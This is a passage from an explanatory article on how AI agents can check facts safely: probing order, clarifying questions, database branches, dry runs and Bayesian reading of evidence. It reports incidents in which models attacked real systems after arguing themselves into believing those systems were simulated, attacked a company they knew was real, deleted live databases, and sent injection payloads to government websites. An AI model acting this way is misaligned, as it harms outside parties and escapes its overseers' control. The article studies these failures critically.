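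Both objections are reasonable, but they apply to different probes. The agent's judgement works tolerably well where a mistake would lose the principal a little money or time, since the principal can notice and correct it. It works badly where a mistake would harm someone who has no say, or where the agent would be judging the limits of its own authority. A shop could therefore let its agent freely read the shop's records and use the provider's test copy, and spend up to £1 on tests that affect only the shop's accounts. A person would have to approve any test that reaches a real customer and any message to someone who hasn't invited it. If the provider hasn't permitted a test, the agent would have to ask the provider, even if the shop had approved it.

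OpenAI already sells agents with roughly this kind of setting. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users set custom rules for what the agents may do on their own, with a separate check before the agents act. Such a check can catch an agent that has rationalized a probe, if it covers whose system the probe would touch as well as what the user has allowed.

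## Choosing and running the least intrusive probe

An agent often has several permitted ways to find out the same fact. It should normally try the least disruptive one first and stop as soon as it knows enough to decide. A sensible default order has six steps:

| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use what is already in hand | What the request, earlier messages and earlier results contain | Whether anything has changed since | Almost never, because it costs so little |
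| 2. Read records and documentation | What has happened, and what the designers intended | What happens in a case nobody has tried | When only a person could know the answer |
| 3. Ask the principal | What the principal wants and knows | How a system that the principal doesn't run behaves | When no answer would change the agent's next step |
| 4. Use a simulation or test copy | How the software behaves in the copy | The effect of anything the copy lacks, such as real traffic | When the doubt is about what the copy lacks |
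| 5. Do a dry run | Which changes a command would make | What those changes would set off elsewhere | When the tool has no dry run, or the action is trivial to undo |
| 6. Run a small live probe | How the live system responds to that action now | How it responds to larger or different actions | When an earlier step has settled the question, or the harm outweighs the answer |

The order isn't fixed, because a later step is sometimes quicker than an earlier one. Building a test copy may take a day, while creating and deleting an empty folder in the agent's own workspace takes a second. Delay can also do more harm than the probe. If a faulty setting is losing a shop £500 a minute and the agent can switch it back instantly, ten minutes spent building a test copy would cost £5,000.

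### Reading before asking

Reading can settle questions that a person might get wrong. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many sales activities each account has. The ActivityHistory table looks like the right place, but it only logs changes. The activities are in two other tables, Task and Event. An agent can discover this by looking at a few rows or at past queries.

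Reading also shows the agent what it needs to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that the agent can fill only by asking a simulated colleague. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps, but only 11% when the researchers removed its tools for inspecting the database. It could still ask as many questions as before, but it had lost the chance to discover the gaps by inspecting the database.

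### What asking the principal achieves

Asking the principal a question is also a probe. According to *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it interrupts the person, delays the work, and erodes trust if it happens too often.

Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks and measured how much agents gained from being able to question a simulated user. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports. One model asked questions about each report, then a separate agent attempted the repair.

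| Experiment | Who asked | Success without questions | Success with questions | Average questions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool-use tasks | GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 1.7 |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 0.8 |
| Same | Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 0.5 |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, software repairs | GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Same | A small model trained to ask | 22.4% | 36.8% | 3.0 |

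Asking questions helped in every row, but more questions didn't always bring a larger gain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, although GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. With the full fault reports, the repair agent succeeded 41.6% of the time, so the small model's three questions recovered most of the lost performance. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier test on incomplete coding tasks, also found that interaction improved performance, by up to 74% in relative terms.

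These gains probably overstate how much asking helps in everyday work. The researchers had deliberately removed information, and the simulated users always replied and knew the missing details. A real user may be asleep or misremember.

### Which questions to ask, and when

A question is useful only if the person can answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that users can often share an error message or say which version of a program they have, but usually can't describe the order in which its internal components run. When the researchers trained the small model without rewarding it for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They suggest that the unhelpful exchanges cluttered the information given to the repair agent. For one fault, the fully trained model asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer.

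The answer to a probe must also be able to change what the agent does. *CONTRA* (2026) tests this for coding agents by generating programs based on different answers to a question and checking whether the programs behave differently. Even advanced models struggled to ask useful questions on the benchmark *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026). On that benchmark, CONTRA's method balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than the alternatives did.

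The best time to ask depends on what is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at set points in their work. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time without clarification, 78% when it came a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. When the agents lacked an input, such as which file to use, the benefit was smaller but faded more slowly.

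Gulati and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a fraction *C* of the agent's steps so far depends on the missing fact, learning it now is worth at most (1 − *C*) times what it was worth at the start. Suppose an agent writing a quarterly report doesn't know whether the user means calendar or financial quarters. If six of its first ten steps assumed calendar quarters, the answer has lost at least 60% of its value. But reading the company's files doesn't depend on the answer, so those steps don't reduce its value. An agent can therefore read before asking about the goal, as long as it doesn't start building.

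The steep decline didn't appear in every kind of task. On code-repair tasks, agents that had the goal clarified nine tenths of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% without clarification. A late question can be much better than none, at least when the agent can still revise its work.

### Getting agents to ask the right amount

Agents left to decide for themselves differ widely in how often they ask questions. In 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The four models that Trinh and colleagues first tested on HiL-Bench succeeded on 75–89% of tasks when given full information, but on only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

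Newer models score much higher on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On its leaderboard, Muse Wonder scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original tests. Results from early 2026 may therefore understate how well current agents ask questions.

Instructions can change how much an agent asks, though their effect varies. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 points with the busy one. The 142 extra questions therefore added about 9 points, which might justify the interruptions for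 a user with time to spare but not for a busy one.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions on commercial coding agents. Telling OpenAI's Codex that it must ask questions, and would fail otherwise, raised its success rate from 7% to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions tested for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%. A rule against relying on answers that the existing code only implied helped Claude Code but not Codex. The rule is compatible with reading the code first, because a pattern in the code may suggest what the user wants without settling it.

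Agents can also ask too many questions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that sets up engineering design calculations from a written brief. The agent asked 45 questions about briefs that already contained everything it needed. The paper also considers a rule that allows questions only about items the agent has marked as assumptions. This rule eliminated the needless questions but lost three correct outcomes, because the agent didn't ask about some of the assumptions it had marked.

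### Test copies and branches

If the agent can't get the answer from records or people, it can try the action on a copy of the system. A copy is useful only for questions about what it reproduces. A payment company's test system may accept every refund instantly because it has no fraud filter. Testing a change on a database copy with 1,000 rows won't show that the same change takes an hour on 100 million rows.

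Copying a large database for every trial is slow, so some databases offer branches. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that the agent can change independently of its parent. The branch shares unchanged data with the parent, so if an agent branches a 500 GB database and changes 2 GB, the system stores only about 2 GB more. The agent can then compare results and delete the branch. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which presents a small database for agents, lists the alternatives to branching: restoring a snapshot of the whole database, copying data to a scratch table and reconciling it by hand, or keeping a separate record of how to undo each change.

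Agents use branches heavily when they have them. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times more branches than people and did 50 times more rollbacks, which return a database to an earlier state.

Ang and colleagues propose "agentic data environments" that cover files, running programs and other tools as well as databases. The environment would let an agent experiment freely in an isolated branch and would also control where data may go. Branching only the database can cause errors, because a program that has stored a description of the old tables in its memory may give wrong answers about the new ones. Their prototype can save 1 GB of memory and files together in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

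Databases can't yet support the heaviest use of branching. Ang and colleagues tested five systems on simulated agents that repeatedly created a branch, changed it and examined the result. None completed the benchmark, even though it doesn't include other users of the database. In a 1,000-step search, Neon completed 3% of the steps because it limits how many branches can exist at once. But an agent checking a single database change may need only one branch, so this limit matters more for large searches than for careful probes.

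A more basic limit is that a branch can't contain the outside world, so deleting it won't recall an email or reverse a payment that the agent sent while working in it. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services could offer their own versions of a branch, or that the environment could imitate those services by replaying past responses. But a replay can't show how a service would respond to a new request, which may be what the agent wants to know.

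Rolling back a live database can erase changes the agent didn't make. If an agent takes a snapshot at 10:00, runs a probe and restores the snapshot at 10:20, it erases every order that customers placed in those 20 minutes. It's safer to prepare an undo that reverses only the agent's own changes.

### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, the version-control program Git can list the files that a clean-up would delete. A dry run uses the live system's current files and settings, so it can expose differences that a test on an old copy would miss.

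A dry run shows only a command's direct effects. A list of 40 records to delete won't show that another program sends customers a cancellation email whenever a record is deleted. The system may also change between the dry run and the real command, so the agent should run the two close together and compare the real result with the list. An unfamiliar tool's dry-run option may make real changes despite its description, so the agent should first try it on a copy of the data.

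Some databases let an agent make a change inside a transaction, inspect the result and cancel it. Unlike a dry run, this temporarily makes the change. It may block other users until the agent cancels, and some counters keep their new values afterwards.

### Designing a live probe

If doubt remains and the answer is worth the risk, the agent can plan a probe of the live system. It should settle six things before it acts:

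1. **The question.** The agent writes down the possible answers and what it would do after each. If it would do the same thing every time, it should drop the probe.
2. **The smallest action that separates the answers.** A tiny action that gives the same result under every explanation disturbs people for nothing. A slightly larger one may be less intrusive overall if it saves three repeats.
3. **A limit.** The agent sets a maximum number of attempts and a finishing time. Retries after a lost connection count too.
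4. **The undo.** It prepares the commands that reverse the probe, tries them on a copy and confirms that it has permission to run them. For effects it can't reverse, it decides in advance who has to accept them.
5. **The label.** The people who may come across the probe should be able to see that it is a test, who is responsible and how to stop it. The label can leave out a confidential purpose but mustn't give a false one.
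6. **The clean-up.** It removes test records and temporary access, checks that they are gone, and tells the principal what remains.

### An example: will a database change break a customer's system?

Suppose a parcel company asks an agent to change its database to store parcel numbers as text instead of whole numbers, so that new ones can contain letters. A retail customer's stock system reads the parcel data every night at 02:00. The agent has to find out whether the change would break that system.

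The request names the retailer and sets a Friday deadline, but it doesn't describe the retailer's software. The database logs show that the retailer's account runs the same query each night, which includes the parcel number. This rules out the easy case, in which the retailer never uses that column. But no parcel number has ever contained a letter, so the logs can't show how the software would handle one.

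The agent's principal, the company's database manager, doesn't run the retailer's system and probably can't say, so the agent asks the manager for permission to contact the retailer's developer. The developer thinks the change will work, but nobody has tried it and the retailer has no test copy. She gets her employer's approval for a short test during working hours.

Next, the agent makes a branch of the parcel company's database, changes the column there and runs the retailer's query, which returns the right rows. The change takes four minutes and stops anyone else from reading the table during that time, so the agent plans to make the real change well away from 02:00.

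A dry run on the live database then shows that the change would remove the retailer's permission to read the data. The retailer reads it through a view, a saved query that works like a table, and the change would delete and recreate that view without the permission. The agent missed this on the branch because it ran the query from its own account, which can read everything. It now adds a command to restore the permission, without which the retailer's import would have failed whatever the parcel numbers looked like.

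The remaining doubt concerns the retailer's own software, which no branch of the parcel company's database can reproduce. There are three possibilities, each leading to a different decision:

| How the retailer's software treats text | Test with digits only | Test with a letter | What the parcel company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any text | Works | Works | Change the column and start using letters |
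| Converts text into a number | Works | Fails | Change the column but delay the letters |
| Rejects all text | Fails | Not needed | Postpone the change |

The agent creates a separate view on the live database. The view contains one invented parcel, whose number is stored as text but contains only digits. The developer imports it once. If that works, the agent adds a letter to the number and she imports it again. Importing both versions together would save a few minutes, but a fault with one could make the software reject both, and the agent then couldn't tell whether the software rejects all numbers stored as text or only those with letters.

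They agree on at most two attempts between 10:00 and 10:30. Beforehand, the agent uses the branch to try its command for deleting the view, and the developer confirms that she can remove a parcel from the stock system. The view has "test" in its name, and the parcel's description gives the reason for the test and the manager's contact details.

Suppose the import works with digits and fails with the letter. The company can change the column before Friday and start using letters once the retailer has updated its software. The agent deletes the view, and the developer confirms that no test parcel remains in the stock system. In its report to the manager, the agent also mentions what it can't remove, such as log entries and any copy of the test parcel in the retailer's backups. The test took half an hour of the developer's time, and without it the first parcel with a letter in its number could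 have stopped the import at two in the morning.

### Acting without looking

An agent can also do harm by checking too little. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only some of the data. According to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, an agent in the coding program Cursor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS with a single command to an online service. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

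Links between folders can mislead an agent in a similar way. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. An agent that empties a temporary folder without checking for such links may delete files stored elsewhere. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and says the alleged deletion took 103 seconds.

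Checks for mistakes like these are usually passive and very cheap. An agent can read the address of the database it is connected to, or list a folder's links before emptying it. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a "test" database is really the live one, and losing the live one would cost £200,000, the expected loss from not checking is £200. Reading the address costs a fraction of a penny. An agent that avoids live probes should still make checks like this before every destructive step.

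Vague instructions make unchecked assumptions more likely. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase such as "the file" could mislead agents more than deleting it. Agents sometimes asked about a missing detail, but when given the vague phrase they often made a confident wrong guess.

Noticing a doubt isn't always enough either. When Trinh and colleagues analysed failures on HiL-Bench, the GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without detecting a gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect one. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A reminder to look for uncertainty might help the GPT models, but Claude needed something to stop it from submitting. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* raises the possibility of requiring an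 agent to resolve every assumption that could change the design before it releases its work. Nobody has tested that rule on the engineering agent, and it could bring back the needless questions if it also applied to trivial assumptions.

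## Reading the result of a probe

An agent can run the right probe carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. In the parcel example, the agent decided before the test what the company would do after each outcome. An agent that waits until after the test to decide can interpret almost any result as support for the explanation that lets it finish its task.

A result should count for more when it better distinguishes between the possible explanations. The *likelihood ratio* measures this as the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. In the audit example, the query was 50 times as common in audits as in ordinary periods, so seeing it multiplied the odds of an audit by 50. A result that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and should leave the agent's belief unchanged, even if it looks striking.

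Suppose a shop tells its agent that it is working on a test copy of the payment provider's system. Before trying out a batch of 500 refunds, the agent checks whether this is true. It starts with a 10% chance that the system is live, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees three things:

| What the agent sees | Probability if live | Probability if a test copy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's real payments | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
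| Today's date on the system clock | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| A reply in under a tenth of a second | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

If the three are independent under each explanation, the agent can multiply the ratios to get 4.75. The odds that the system is live become 4.75 to 9, or a chance of about 35%. A careless agent might dismiss the payments as a sign of a very realistic copy and count only the fast reply, which would put the chance at 5%. But the 10% in the table already accounts for realistic copies, so this agent would be counting that possibility twice.

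### A model that tested its surroundings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models made this kind of mistake, or a related one. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they attacked systems belonging to real organisations.

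One of them was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. It worked on its assigned target until the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) running tests and reasoning about whether this internet was real.

The results were mixed. The digital fingerprint of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites' identities, exactly matched the published one. But a well-known public file store seemed to be missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought too fast for a real connection through its proxy. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, with the clock set to a future date.

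A replica good enough to pass every test would give the same results as the real internet, so passing the tests could not favor a replica over the real internet. To conclude that it was in a replica, the model would have needed a good reason to expect one before testing. Suppose it had begun with a 90% chance of a small simulation, 9.9% of an accidental connection to the real internet and 0.1% of a full replica. Finding a wide range of working public services would rule out the small simulation, but the real internet would still be 99 times as likely as the replica.

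After reaching its conclusion, the model used it to interpret new evidence. It scanned nearby addresses, assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. Much later, it noticed the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

### The same evidence, read twice

Anthropic checked whether the model had read its evidence fairly by showing each item from the testing period to a separate instance of the same model. That instance judged that 66% of the items pointed to the real internet. During the task, the model had labelled only 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the other 7%.

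A difference of that size can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an agent has 12 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable under one explanation as under the other, and starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the internet is real. If eight pieces favour a real internet and four favour a simulation, the odds become 16 to 9, or a 64% probability that it is real. If the agent misreads four of those eight as favouring a simulation, the odds become 1 to 144, or 0.7%.

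The 66% may not be correct. Some items mean more to a reader who knows what came before, such as a fast reply that is surprising only because the traffic passes through a proxy. A share of items also isn't a probability, because one matching fingerprint may deserve more weight than several odd delays. But the model's mistake wasn't a fluke, since it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time when Anthropic replayed the testing period.

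The model's decision to stop was less reliable than it first appeared. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if the same cause kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

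Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate from 5.5% to zero. Adding to the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real raised it to 100%. The model's behaviour therefore depended heavily on whether it concluded that its target was real, but the evidence influenced that conclusion too little.

This also weakened the model's stated principles. Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it still continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. A rule against attacking real systems has no effect if the agent can always decide that the system isn't real.

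When Anthropic asked the model about its reasoning, every answer included an admission of at least some bias, and 28% also reversed the model's earlier position that the internet was not real. The question had already described the bias, though, so its wording may have made agreement more likely.

### A model that ran no tests

Claude Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it had noted that the repository's website "smells like the REAL internet". At its next step, it reasoned that if the site was real, publishing there would be an attack on the real world, but then it decided that it was in a simulation.

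Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the incidents, gives two of the model's reasons. The model didn't recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine, and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. A model should expect to see dates later than its training data wherever it runs, so the date's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

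In its reasoning during the task, Mythos 5 clearly labelled about 1% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address whether the rest was real or simulated. Separate instances shown the same items in isolation judged 79% of them to be probable signs of real systems. The 1% isn't directly comparable to the research model's 31%, which covers only the period when that model was deliberately testing its surroundings.

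Mythos 5 also became more certain over time that its actions would not affect real systems. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether they might. It acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of its answers shortly after committing to publish the package, but this fell close to zero by the time it published.

Reading the evidence more fairly might not have been enough to prevent the attack. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them, and in one it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

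Mythos 5 held back only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the output included a statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

The model tended to drop smaller doubts when questioned. When it conceded some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 1–2% without new evidence.

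### A model that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When it couldn't find the secret on its assigned target, it searched for anything else belonging to the exercise's fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It identified the company's website and users as real but attacked anyway, downloading and altering user records.

The model assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the website was reachable from the exercise network. Neither fact is good evidence of permission, because a search for a name tends to find things with that name, and an open internet connection makes every public website reachable. In replays of key moments, the model's reasoning included questions about who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

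More evidence that the company was real barely reduced how often the model interacted with the company's system, because the model already believed the company was real. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the model interacted with the system in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of those interactions were reading. A more forceful note from the user reduced it to zero.

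Direct questions about permission also worked well. Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no such permission.

The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it too treated outside systems as part of the exercise. Only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated organisation.

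### Arguments that favour one answer

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

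The institute's researchers later asked models whether the project's maintainer was a real person, which he or she was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, list 15 types of clearly invalid argument that appeared in the answers. These are some of them:

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | What is wrong with it |
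|---|---|---|
| The project contains instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The project invites contributions | 49% | Many real projects do |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is part of the solution |
| The project matches the exercise's theme | 21% | The model found it by searching for that theme |
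| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

All 15 types of argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. A merely careless agent should make mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

New evidence does not explain the model's growing confidence either. In 25 simulated continuations of the attack, Mythos 5 wrote more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues then gave another model, Claude Opus 5, the results of Mythos 5's actions without its reasoning, and told Opus 5 to consider only likelihood ratios. Opus 5 found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

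### What Anthropic concludes

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation, since their prompts ruled out internet access and such exercises often include realistic details. That is a fair defence of the models' initial belief, but it doesn't explain why they interpreted the same evidence so differently outside the task.

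By September, Anthropic had changed its view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. One problem it now identifies is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. It doesn't regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment, because the models pursued only their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they did.

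Anthropic found no single cause, but it raises the possibility that models are inclined to conclude they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations.

Its methods do not settle whether the models sincerely misread the evidence or knew that their reading was wrong. A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it, and its answers to later questions change with the wording. Replays start from transcripts that may already contain harmful actions, and those actions can make further harm more likely. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced descriptions of a real system. But the tool's output can be false, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

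Reading the evidence more fairly can help an agent that has misjudged its surroundings, but if the agent would carry on even after judging them correctly, someone else has to stop it.

Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check every verdict by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as evidence read in and out of context, than in any single percentage. Anthropic was also studying its own models, and it has given METR, an outside evaluation organisation, access to investigate independently. All the cases come from exercises that told a model to break into something. An agent checking refunds isn't told to do that, but it may still be under pressure to finish a task, which Järviniemi and colleagues suspect led to the bad arguments.

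### Deciding in advance what a result means

When an agent plans a probe, it should write down the possible results and roughly how likely each one is under each explanation. For the shop's agent, this means filling in the probabilities in the first table before looking at the system. The research model could have measured how long replies normally took through its proxy before deciding that 0.155 seconds was too fast.

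Writing this down also exposes arguments that no result could count against. If seeing real payments would make it more likely that the system is live, not seeing them must make it less likely. Mythos 5 took realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation. If it would also have taken crude details as signs of a simulation, it couldn't have used the level of detail to judge whether the system was real.

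This won't cover every case, because some results are unexpected and the agent's probabilities may be biased. The experiments also don't show that any of these models would have stopped if it had written down its interpretations first. But writing them down would make it harder for the agent to change its standards after seeing the result, and would let its principal check whether it had.

### Letting someone else judge the evidence

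When a harmful action depends on the answer, a person or a separate instance of the model should judge the evidence. The judge should see the raw results but not the agent's reasoning, which can be persuasive. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems largely accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. The judge should also estimate how probable each result is under both explanations, as Opus 5 did for Järviniemi and colleagues.

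Judging items one at a time prevents an early conclusion from influencing the rest, but someone still has to combine the judgments and account for items that share a source. Ten pages from the same server may be little more than one piece of evidence. A separate instance of the same model may also share the agent's blind spots, such as surprise at the date, so a different model or a person is a better judge when the stakes are high.

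Asking the agent to investigate again isn't enough. When Järviniemi and colleagues told Mythos 5 to investigate whether the maintainer was real, it never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models often did. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it is hard to say which conclusion was right, but the difference between the models is still a reason not to leave the judgment to the agent that is trying to continue.

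### Treating doubt as a reason to stop

Even a fair reading often leaves some doubt. The shop's agent ended with a 35% chance that the system was live. If it is, the 500 test refunds will reach real customers, and the shop may have to take the money back. The expected number of customers affected is about 170, and even at the careless agent's 5% estimate it is about 26. Asking the shop to confirm which system this is would take a minute.

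An agent should stop if it has genuine doubt about whether its next action could harm other people, even without proof that those people are real. Mythos 5 should have abandoned its plan when it estimated a 5% chance that the target was real, because stopping would only have left an exercise unfinished, while being wrong would have harmed strangers. OpenAI's rule that a model should treat side effects as real by default has the same purpose.

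Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was real and attacked it anyway, so the agent also needs to check separately whether it has permission to act. Before acting on an unfamiliar system, it can write down who gave permission and whether that permission covers the system. If it can't name anyone entitled to give permission, it should stop and report what it has found.

Such an agent can still be useful for security testing, even though practice targets are supposed to look real, because it only has to stop actions that might harm outsiders and can keep working on targets it knows are in scope. The people who set the exercise can remove much of the remaining doubt by listing those targets. None of the prompts in the four incidents listed them, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if they had.

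## What to do when the permitted ways of finding out fail

An agent can try every permitted way of finding something out and still not have the answer. The information may never have been published, the user may not know it, or a website may require a login that the agent doesn't have. The agent can escalate as long as each step stays within its scope, as when the agent in the parcel example moved from old logs to a small live test. When no permitted steps remain, it should stop and report that it couldn't find the answer. In 2026, agents with ordinary research questions repeatedly went further and attacked the websites that held the data.

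### From looking things up to attacking websites

Much of the evidence comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The agents were apparently answering a question from DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors in 2017–18 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Answering it requires eight figures, two for each state.

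Some of the requests were guesses. The site identifies each school year by a number, and the agents often tried the numbers in order until they found the right year. At one point they spent 40 seconds sending strange values, including zero, a negative number and a blank, where the site expected a state's number. They then attempted an injection, adding text to a query to try to get past the site's filters. The attempt failed, and the department said it had seen no impact on its services.

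The strange values are weak evidence of an attack, because a program that misunderstood the format might also send them. Cable and colleagues say the purpose of these values is unclear. The injection text is much stronger evidence, since an ordinary user would have almost no reason to send it.

Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, received 899 requests on 28 May and 9 June from agents apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack payloads, inputs designed to exploit a weakness in a system. These attempts appear to have failed. Canada said there was no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

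A week before publishing those two cases, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described agents' attempts to hack three other providers of public data (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). In each case, the agents turned to attacks after normal methods had failed. The agents sent only a few payloads, and the researchers found no sign that any worked. The researchers can't rule out a success elsewhere, because the public records they used are incomplete.

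The link to OpenAI is stronger for some of the five targets than for others:

| Target | Date in 2026 | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | Direct link to a large group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed was its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
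| US Department of Education | 17 June | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Direct link to the same group as Data USA |

The Education Department tag is suggestive, but anyone can add a tag to a request. Only about one request in 20 had the tag, though nearly all of those matched the benchmark question.

### The Medicare breach

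OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to Australian government websites by the company's models during training and evaluation in June. Gibson (2026) quotes the statement at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The most serious case involved an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked it to work out, from published statistics, how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different communities in the state of Victoria.

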